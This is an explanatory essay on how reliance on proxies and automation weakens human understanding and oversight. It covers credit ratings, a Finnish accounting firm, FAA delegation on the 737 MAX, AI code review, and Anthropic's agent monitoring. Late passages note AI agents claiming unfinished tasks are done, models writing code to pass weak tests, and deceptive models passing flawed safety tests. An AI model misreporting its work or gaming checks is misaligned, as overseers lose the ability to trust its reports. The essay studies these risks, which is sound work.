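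The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) called on regulators to remove credit rating agency (CRA) ratings from laws and standards, and on firms to strengthen their own assessments. The principles were also meant to prevent "cliff effects", in which a downgrade takes a bond below a threshold written into the rules and many investors sell at once. G20 leaders endorsed them in November 2010. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law after the crisis, had already required federal agencies in July 2010 to find every reference to credit ratings in their regulations within a year, and to replace those references with another standard of creditworthiness.

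Dodd-Frank also tried to restore the incentive to screen. *Evaluating Policies to Prevent Another Crisis* (2014) identifies mandatory risk retention as a key provision of the Act. This rule generally requires firms that securitise loans to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. In the example with the $500 interview, a lender that bears 5% of the losses saves only $100 by interviewing an applicant, so it still wouldn't hold the interview. It would have to bear at least a quarter of the losses to recover the interview's cost.

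Progress in reducing reliance on credit ratings was slow. According to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, a later progress report by the Financial Stability Board found that authorities "need to accelerate work to end the mechanistic reliance" of both regulators and market participants. The report also said that alternatives were hard to find. Firms may have lost the ability to do without ratings, as the feedback loop would predict. An equally plausible explanation is that ratings are cheap and small investors never had the staff to analyse thousands of bonds.

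Removing a proxy from the rules doesn't force anyone to use judgement, because a regulator can substitute another proxy. The standard method in the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, uses credit ratings to decide how much capital a bank needs against loans to foreign governments. Section 939A ruled out that method in the United States, so American bank regulators replaced the ratings with country risk classifications from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, which a bank can still look up without studying the borrower.

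## Case reports from an accounting firm and an aircraft regulator

Loan records show what lenders did but not what their staff still knew. In two other cases, investigators looked inside a single organisation, where relying on proxies could weaken people's understanding and weaker understanding could make the same people rely on proxies more. One is a Finnish accounting firm that stopped using a software program after years of use. The other is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months.

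### An accounting firm without its software

A company's fixed assets are the things it uses for years, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each one over its life, and the amount for each year is its depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it claims for tax. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, and in the first year the company writes off €10,000 in its accounts but claims €20,000 for tax. An accountant has to record the €10,000 difference and track it in later years. If nobody does this for several years, across hundreds of machines, the figures stop matching and the cause is hard to find.

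Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm with nearly 1,000 employees that does fixed-asset accounting for other companies. Its accountants did much of this work by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. An accountant entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the depreciation, kept the accounts and tax figures consistent, and filled in a form identical to the tax office's own. It also updated itself when the law changed and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

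In 2015, managers decided to run everything on one system and replaced both the specialised program and the main accounting software with a product that had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants went back to Excel and found that they no longer knew how to do the work. For months nobody recorded the differences between accounts and tax, because the old program had done it and the accountants hadn't realised it was necessary. One accountant recalled that the people planning the new system had left out a "luxury feature" without knowing that it made these entries. The firm discovered the mistake when clients and the tax office asked why balance sheets didn't match, and it had to pay consultants from the old program's vendor to correct them.

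The researchers found this case by accident. In November 2016 they were interviewing staff about automation and professional identity when three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling. By 2020 the researchers had held 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom 13 worked at the firm, two at the vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms. To avoid leading people, they didn't use the term "skill erosion" until an interviewee raised the subject.

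### The diagram, arrow by arrow

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues summarise the case in a cause-and-effect diagram. They adapted it from Shifting the Burden, a management research template in which a quick fix for a problem weakens the lasting solution. Coffee, for example, relieves tiredness but makes it easier to neglect sleep, so the drinker needs more coffee. At the accounting firm, the problem was burdensome work and the quick fix was the program. The lasting solution was to do or supervise the work attentively, which the researchers call "mindful conduction". This builds skill, which eventually makes the work easier.

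The loop that erodes an individual's skill has these arrows:

| Cause and effect | Evidence from the firm |
|---|---|
| Burdensome work increases reliance | The team leader welcomed the program because it would free up time |
| Reliance increases complacency | Accountants saw the program make no mistakes and stopped worrying |
| Complacency reduces attention | They stopped following the calculations, learning the rules and checking the reports |
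| Less attention reduces skill, after a delay | In 2015 they could not do the work by hand |
| Less skill makes the work more burdensome | Manual work after 2015 was slow and full of uncertainty |

The last effect leads back to the first cause. (Reliance also makes the work less burdensome straight away, which is why people choose the quick fix.)

The researchers divide attention into three parts, and the interviews describe a decline in each. The first is awareness of the activity. The program could explain any step at the press of a key, but the accountants rarely asked it to. The second is maintaining competence. One accountant often stopped paying attention during training on new tax rules because the program would apply them anyway. The third is assessing the output. Accountants were legally responsible for the reports they sent to the tax office but did not examine them. When the office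 replied with questions, one accountant simply copied in the program's suggested answers.

Managers have their own loop in the diagram. Reliance on the program saved time, which improved the firm's performance. Managers saw the benefit and no harm, so they did little to make anyone keep up their skills. They assigned one accountant, the "key user", to attend outside courses and pass on the lessons. They encouraged the others to attend but didn't require it, and nobody tested what they knew. When managers decided to drop the program, the key user left the firm.

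Most of these arrows have at least some support in the interviews, but the one that closes the loop is weak. In the diagram, lost skill increases reliance only by making the work more burdensome, and between 2008 and 2015 the program did that work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was hidden until somebody needed to do the work by hand. A burden the accountants didn't feel can't have led them to rely on the program more. By their own account, their reliance grew because the program kept getting things right. The team leader who introduced it also understood the work well, so people could want the program without having lost any skill.

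The researchers fitted their findings to the Shifting the Burden template, which already contains a loop in which the quick fix creates a need for more of itself. This may explain why their diagram forms a closed loop anyway.

The interviews suggest a more direct path that the diagram leaves out. One idea the researchers classified as reliance on the program's output is that a report is hard to assess without understanding how it was produced. An accountant who can't judge a report has to accept it or ask somebody else, even if her workload is light. This is the simplest form of the first link, but the researchers don't report whether anyone checked less for this reason.

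Events after 2015 provide better evidence for the first link. The accountants pleaded with managers to automate the work again, and the firm hired consultants from the vendor for cases its own staff couldn't handle. Hiring the consultants is the stronger evidence, because the firm would have needed them less if its staff had kept their old skills. The accountants might have asked for automation even with their skills intact, because the manual work was tedious.

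### Why nobody noticed

The tax office and the auditors had no complaints about the firm's reports. Managers could reasonably take this as a sign that the department was doing well, and they were right about the reports. When the accountants did the work by hand, correct reports were also a decent proxy for their skill. That stopped being true once the program produced the reports, which would have been just as good if everyone in the department had forgotten the rules.

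Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, made the same point when he called the program "too perfect" in an interview with Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact*. With a less reliable program, the accountants would have had to investigate its mistakes and would have learned from them, as Bainbridge's plant operators learned from frequent alarms.

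The accountants couldn't easily notice the loss themselves either. Someone who has forgotten how to do a calculation may remember that it exists and look it up. But some of these accountants didn't know that the program recorded the differences between accounts and tax, so they couldn't ask for that function in the new system. Even the head of the department, who was highly skilled in this work, was surprised when she asked where certain figures came from and an accountant said they came from the program's report.

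Ignorance also led managers to reduce their reliance on the program, whereas in the loop it increases reliance. They removed the program partly because they didn't know how much it did or how far their staff depended on it. Had they understood the loss of skill, they would have had a good reason to keep the program, at least until they had retrained people.

### How the skill came back

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018, conference paper) describes the recovery in more detail. The accountants could still open old client records in the discontinued program. They copied its finished tax forms into Excel and worked backwards to find out how it had calculated each figure. They then compared its past results with their own. They also read the regulations, solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals for colleagues. The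 firm sent them on courses run by the chamber of commerce and kept paying the vendor's consultants for the hardest cases.

According to the later paper, managers made training compulsory and expected whole teams to know the rules instead of relying on the team leader. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. As they learned, they needed to consult their instructions less often, and the work became easier. The firm then tried again to automate some of the repetitive steps.

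In terms of the two-equation model, recovery was possible but slow, and it depended on knowledge that survived outside the department, in the old program, at the vendor and in the courses. A firm whose vendor had closed might have taken much longer. Recovery also meant that one accountant, who used to do mainly ordinary bookkeeping, now spent most of her time on fixed assets, and she disliked the change. The accounting manager valued the regained knowledge but thought that the firm's thin profit margins made more automation unavoidable, so financial pressure alone could push the firm back towards reliance, however much its staff knew.

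### What one firm's memories can establish

Nobody measured the accountants' skill before 2008 or while they used the program. The account of their decline relies on their memories, collected in interviews that began after the program was gone. Those memories differ even on how long the firm used the program, which the 2018 paper reports as over a decade and the 2023 paper as seven years. Passages also differ on whether the entries were missing for some months, one year or two years.

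Only four of the people interviewed had experienced skill erosion themselves, and not all four had forgotten a skill they once had. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues compare one accountant who had lost the skill with another who never acquired it because they had always used the program. Both cases count as skill erosion, but they call for different remedies. The firm could have prevented the second kind by having newcomers account for some assets by hand before they used the program.

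The firm replaced its main accounting system at the same time, and any change of that size would probably have caused some of the confusion. Tax rules had also changed almost every year, so an accountant with a perfect memory of 2008 would still have been out of date in 2015. These changes are unlikely to explain everything, since the accountants had stopped doing some steps so completely that they didn't know the steps existed. But the changes make it impossible to tell how much skill the accountants lost because of the program.

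The researchers showed their diagram to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it clear and true to their experience. That makes the diagram plausible, though people may agree too readily with a sensible story about their own profession. A comparison would be more informative, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest finding several firms that used the same program, some of which dropped it and some of which kept it. Giving accountants in both groups the same cases to do by hand would show whether the loss was general. To test the first link, the researchers could also ask which accountants wanted to hand the cases back to a program, and whether the least skilled wanted this most.

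### A regulator that let the manufacturer check for it

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft model, the FAA has to certify its design. US law allows the agency to delegate parts of this work. Under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, selected Boeing employees checked whether designs met the rules and approved them on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office kept some of the checks and supervised Boeing's. Most countries' aviation authorities delegate in a similar way, partly because manufacturers employ experts a regulator would struggle to hire.

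The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing designed it for certain high-speed turns, then extended it to low-speed flight and made it much more aggressive. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with the software. It depended on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, it could repeat its commands, and it had too much power to move the stabiliser. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

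The FAA then asked a team of 29 people, from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a process that relied on compliance, meaning that a design meets every applicable rule. Compliance is a proxy for safety that works well when the rules cover the ways an aircraft can fail, but less well when new software interacts with old systems in ways no rule anticipates.

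The MCAS safety assessment shows how the proxy and the target diverged. One kind of MCAS failure had "hazardous" consequences, so its probability could be at most one in ten million. The assessment met this limit by multiplying the probability of the failure by one in a thousand, a figure for the chance that the aircraft was in a certain range of flight conditions. This allowed the failure itself to have a probability as high as one in ten thousand. The reviewers thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant to help choose flight tests and didn't belong in this calculation.

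In the other calculation, Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise a malfunction within one second and respond correctly within another three. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot should be able to counteract. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The reviewers found no studies that supported this figure and several that found much longer times, including a NASA study of working airline pilots.

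The three-second part of that assumption dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The reviewers pointed out that as autopilots became more reliable, regulators could no longer assume that pilots watched so closely. Reliance on automation had probably made this proxy less accurate without anyone trying to game it. Because the number stayed in the guidance, a manufacturer could keep using it.

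### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and limited involvement in its certification, so it couldn't independently judge whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The FAA's Boeing office had delegated a high percentage of approvals. In some cases, its engineers had limited experience and knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

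The review also found that Boeing didn't update some certification documents when MCAS changed, and never presented the software to the FAA as one complete function. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that sets training requirements wasn't fully aware of the software. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the review found Boeing had withheld key information and the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

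The US Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions, reporting in June 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known about the more powerful version of MCAS, while key certification engineers said they had not. A second report, in February 2021, found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Much of the FAA's ignorance may have had little to do with skill, since even an engineer with thirty years' experience can't assess a change that nobody tells her about. Still, expertise and information are hard to separate here. A more experienced engineer might have asked what would happen if the single sensor failed, and it would have been harder to hide changes from an engineer who had worked on the design herself. By this reasoning, delegation kept important information from the FAA, which supports the second link,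 but none of these findings shows that it had made FAA engineers worse at their jobs.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing's chief project engineer for the aircraft had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Delegating a decision is easiest to defend when it goes to someone who knows more, but here a senior engineer at the company given the authority didn't know enough either.

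### Whether lost expertise led to delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review comes closest to giving evidence for the first link when it recommends that the FAA employ enough experienced engineers that a shortage would not constrain its decisions about which checks to keep. This implies that the FAA might delegate a check because it has nobody able to do it. The review's accompanying finding is more cautious, stating that staff shortages "may have contributed" to too few FAA specialists working on the aircraft.

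A shortage of expertise in one programme doesn't show that the office once had more, because new software may have needed specialists whom the FAA had never employed. The reviewers stressed that aircraft systems were becoming more complex and more connected. That would make designs harder for a regulator to understand and give it more reason to rely on the manufacturer's experts. Greater complexity could therefore have caused both the FAA's lack of understanding and its delegation to the manufacturer.

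The House committee offered a different explanation. After an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, it blamed "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. A captured regulator might delegate just as much even if its engineers were excellent. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". The international review also found signs of pressure, but on the Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA. If their approvals depended partly on keeping managers happy, the FAA was relying on a proxy with the fault that Goodhart and Campbell described.

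The reviewers thought that even extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays engaged and supervises it properly. If so, the FAA could rely on Boeing for most of the work and still understand enough of it to notice a problem. But the same office had to do both the FAA's own checks and the supervision, and the reviewers doubted that it had enough people for both.

### Taking authority back

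In November 2019, while the 737 MAX was still grounded, the FAA told Boeing that the agency itself would issue all airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In February 2022 it took the same step for the 787, after manufacturing defects. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The problems with MCAS arose earlier, in the approval of the design, so inspecting each new 737 MAX more carefully would not have revealed that the design relied on a single sensor.

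Congress changed the rules for design approvals in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. The FAA must also validate the assumptions about human behaviour in an airliner's safety assessments before it delegates their review. To do this for MCAS, a regulator would have had to ask where the four-second figure for pilot response came from. The Act also authorised money to recruit engineers and human-factors specialists, so it addresses the FAA's own understanding as well as the rules of delegation.

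The FAA could still miss defects when it issued the certificates itself. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines because four bolts were missing. The aircraft had received its certificate in October 2023, when the FAA was issuing all of them. The bolts belonged behind the cabin wall, out of sight, so an inspector of the finished aircraft would have had little chance of noticing that they were missing.

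On 26 September 2025, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA based the decision on a review of Boeing's production quality, and said the change would free inspectors to spend more time watching aircraft being built. Boeing had kept its wider authorisation throughout, and the FAA had renewed it for three years from June 2025.

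If inspectors spend the time saved on the factory floor, letting the manufacturer issue some certificates again could improve the FAA's understanding, because inspectors would see the bolts before wall panels covered them. This is one reason not to treat the number of delegated tasks as a measure of reliance. A regulator that signs half the certificates and spends the remaining time studying how the manufacturer works may learn more than one that signs them all. The FAA also doesn't seem to have delegated the work because it had lost the ability to do it, since it had issued the 737 MAX certificates itself for almost six years.

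### Which arrows each case documents

| Causal claim | Accounting firm | FAA and Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance reduces people's skill | Supported by the memories of a few accountants | Not shown |
| Reliance hides what matters | Correct reports hid the staff's loss of skill | Delegation and missing documents hid how MCAS had changed |
| Less understanding increases reliance | Supported after 2015, when the firm needed consultants | Implied by a recommendation about staffing |
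| Other causes increase reliance | Complicated tax law, saved time and a reliable program | Complex aircraft, staff shortages and alleged regulatory capture |

The accounting firm's case comes closer than the regulator's to showing the whole loop, because the same people relied on a program, lost skill and then needed more outside help. But they needed more help only after managers had taken the program away, and the firm soon reversed this by retraining them. While the program was running, the accountants did not need to respond to their loss of skill.

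The FAA's records could provide a better test of the first link. Researchers would need yearly data on how experienced each certification office's engineers were and what share of checks the office kept for itself. The most useful years would be those after a hiring freeze or a wave of retirements, which reduce expertise without making aircraft more complicated. If offices that lost a larger number of experienced engineers then delegated more checks on similar aircraft, even where they had enough staff hours to do them, lost expertise would be the likely reason.

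## Software and AI research in which AI does the work and helps to judge it

Nobody tested the Finnish accountants while they were losing their skills, so researchers had to rely on what the accountants remembered. Software companies keep much better records. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before she merges them. The company's records show who wrote and reviewed each change and how long the review took. Researchers can use them to follow, month by month, how a company hands both the writing and the checking of code to AI, but not to measure how well anyone understood the code.

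### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company put no limit on spending for AI coding tools, so its gains are probably larger than a typical firm's.

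The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

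The increase in pull requests doesn't seem to come from developers splitting one change into several, which would be an easy way to game the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Longer working hours also explain little of the increase. It isn't clear from the records whether the extra code was useful, and AI tools may write more lines to do the same job.

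The larger change was in how the company checked its code. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests, earlier | Share by the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
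| Approval by a person without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing wrong. Still, if reviewers had read the additional pull requests just as carefully, they would probably have commented on more of them.

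The company's waiting times also became a misleading measure of its review backlog. During 2025, the time from the first piece of code to the merge rose for the slowest tenth of pull requests, until they took about 66 hours or more. It then fell in early 2026 because the company sent less of its code through careful human review. Among pull requests on which a person had commented, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and fell only to about 73, still above its earlier level of about 63.

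### Steady quality or weaker checking

Two common measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

The simplest explanation is that the AI reviewers reviewed well and the code was as good as before. But the merge rate would also stay high if the reviewers approved almost everything. The revert rate is more informative because careless review should let through more faulty changes that somebody later has to revert, though this depends on somebody noticing the faults.

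Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault. At first, reviewers catch 60 of these. Developers notice half of the 40 that get through and revert those 20 changes. Later, reviewers catch only 40. Developers now know the code less well, so they notice only a third of the 60 that get through and again revert 20 changes. The revert rate is 2% both times, but the faults left in the program have doubled from 20 to 40.

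A rise in bug fixes could be a sign of such faults. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. They may have been clearing old bugs that nobody used to have time for, or repairing new code that AI had written badly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also about 5 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were just busier.

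He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but acknowledge that their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They did not have people inspect the merged code. Engineers could look for faults in a random sample of changes from 2024 and 2026 without knowing which year each came from. That would show much more directly than the revert rate whether checking had become weaker.

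### Why people read less of the code

The company turned to AI reviewers because its engineers had more code than they had time to read, not because they had lost their understanding. Engineers who understood every line would have had the same backlog. The case illustrates the gap between the cost to automate and the cost to verify that Catalini and colleagues describe, but it provides no evidence for the first link in the feedback loop.

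The case is more useful for the second link, because reliance on automated review rose after an order from management. People learn how a program works by reviewing their colleagues' changes, so engineers who read less of the code probably know less about it. But He and colleagues did not measure what the engineers knew, so the loss of knowledge is an inference.

Data from other organisations suggest that the heaviest users of AI get the least human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share stayed level from early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappears when the figures are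 weighted by contributor, so a small number of very productive people probably account for most of the gap.

The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the contributors who run many AI agents. Some of that decline comes from new projects entering the data. In projects that were active throughout, the typical rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before anyone used such agents, to 40%. So even then these people worked with less review than others, perhaps because colleagues trusted them or because they worked mostly alone. People also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over the period, which, according to the paper, may be a sign of reduced attention.

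### Much more code and a few more releases

Finished software has increased much more slowly than code. The two might have increased at about the same rate if people had stopped checking AI's work altogether. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is developed. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and estimated how much activity increased at each stage, from lines of code to *releases*, the packaged versions people can install.

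| Measure of activity | Level after adopting all three kinds of AI tool, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The three kinds of tool are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. Together they raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180%, but releases by only 30%.

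Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and their estimates imply that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. (The elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25.) A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

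output = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

This is modest evidence that the loop had not run away in software by early 2026, since people still limited how much code reached users. But they may have done so by deciding what was worth building rather than by checking how well the code worked. The same bottleneck gives companies a strong reason to automate review. At the company with the 2× target, merged pull requests could double partly because AI had taken over so much of the checking. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is under similar pressure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and The Decoder reports that human code review had become the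 bottleneck there.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to attract users, and the data fit both explanations. Either way, a manager who used commits as a proxy for useful software would have greatly overestimated the benefit of AI.

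### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic now publishes an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, called the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and Anthropic counted none of the work as AL5.

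Anthropic produced the figure by having its own models rate internal records, such as Slack messages, which can be ambiguous. If a researcher writes that Claude ran an experiment overnight, the rating depends on a guess about whether she had already solved the hard part herself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss as rating error, but people would need to rate a sample of the same records to establish how accurate the 26% is.

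The index measures delegation. By definition, a person supervises all work at AL4, but the index doesn't measure how much of that work the person reads or could explain. Two companies could both score 26% even if the researchers at one understood every experiment and those at the other approved anything with a convincing summary.

Anthropic's figures on monitoring show more clearly how much checking AI does. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor examined every action before an agent took it, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. Another automated system reads the records afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand, so there must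 be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every one or two million by this route. (They also see agents' work in the course of their own.)

No company could employ enough people to read 50 million transcripts a week, so without the automated monitors nobody would check most of this activity. The monitors therefore improve oversight, even though they increase reliance on automated evaluation. The low rate of blocked actions is ambiguous in the same way as the low revert rate, because it could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses what they do wrong. People could find out which by reading a random sample of the transcripts neither system flagged.

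### What outsiders found when they looked

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has twice examined Anthropic's claims about its own research. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. So asking people instead of models does not by itself produce a good measure.

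METR then spent about 11 weeks, from August to October, analysing internal data and interviewing employees. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI itself explained much of the increase. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions. Outside experts can therefore learn a lot if a company lets them in, but readers of the published report know less than METR does, just as the FAA's engineers knew less about MCAS than Boeing's did.

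METR's estimate depends partly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems and can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main benchmarks for AI programming, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model writes a solution, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function to have a particular name that the problem never mentions.

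That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The auditors looked only at problems that models often failed, so the proportion among the rest is probably lower. The flawed tests made models' scores too low, but OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate their scores. By then, a small difference between two models' scores was weak evidence of which was the better programmer.

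OpenAI decided that the benchmark SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the feedback loop, since people who understood programming noticed that a proxy had become misleading and stopped relying on it. But it took them a long time. Programmers had screened the problems in 2024, which is why the benchmark is called "Verified", and many of the flaws survived that screening.

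### Why reviewers may miss errors in safety research by AI

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but nobody can safely test whether a very powerful AI system would cause a disaster by giving it the chance to do so. Researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Several AI researchers have proposed that AI agents do an increasing share of this research, with each generation helping to establish whether the next is safe.

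Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this plan could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. They start with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding whether a model that behaves honestly in a test would also behave honestly when it mattered. If people train agents on their own flawed judgements of such tasks, the agents will learn to make the errors that people approve of.

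People make errors in safety research too. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why reviewers may miss more of them when AI does the work:

1. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. The errors that remain are therefore the ones that people are least likely to notice, as in the programs that Wen and colleagues' models wrote to pass simple tests.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under examination that it is taking a test for deception.
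3. The research may come to depend on arguments that people can't follow.
4. Agents that share the same training and data tend to make the same mistakes, so ten papers that agree may amount to little more evidence than one.

Shared mistakes can have a large effect. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, that a safe model passes every test, and that a deceptive one passes half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 0.1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any model pass, the same results leave about a 9% chance that it is deceptive, which is roughly 90 times higher. A reviewer might read the papers on all ten tests carefully, find no error in any of them and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

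In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think that safety research can't depend on this, because an undiscovered mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system. They also expect agents to produce so much research that reviewers will have to hurry. In a later stage of automation, agents would invent the measures of safety as well as the methods for improving them, and a flaw in one measure would affect all the work that depended on it.

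Bowkis and colleagues' argument includes both links in the feedback loop. Reviewers who can't follow the research have to trust the agents' conclusions, and agents trained on reviewers' approval produce errors that are harder to see. But they argue from how agents learn and didn't measure how many errors reviewers miss. The mistakes they cite in current models, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task, are mostly easy to catch, though they expect harder ones later.

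### Whether distrust or better tools would help

Reviewers who know about these problems can trust AI-written research less. If a reviewer suspects that all ten tests share a flaw, she can report a 9% risk instead of a falsely reassuring 0.1%. This safeguard would fail only if people were naive about AI as well as bad at spotting its errors.

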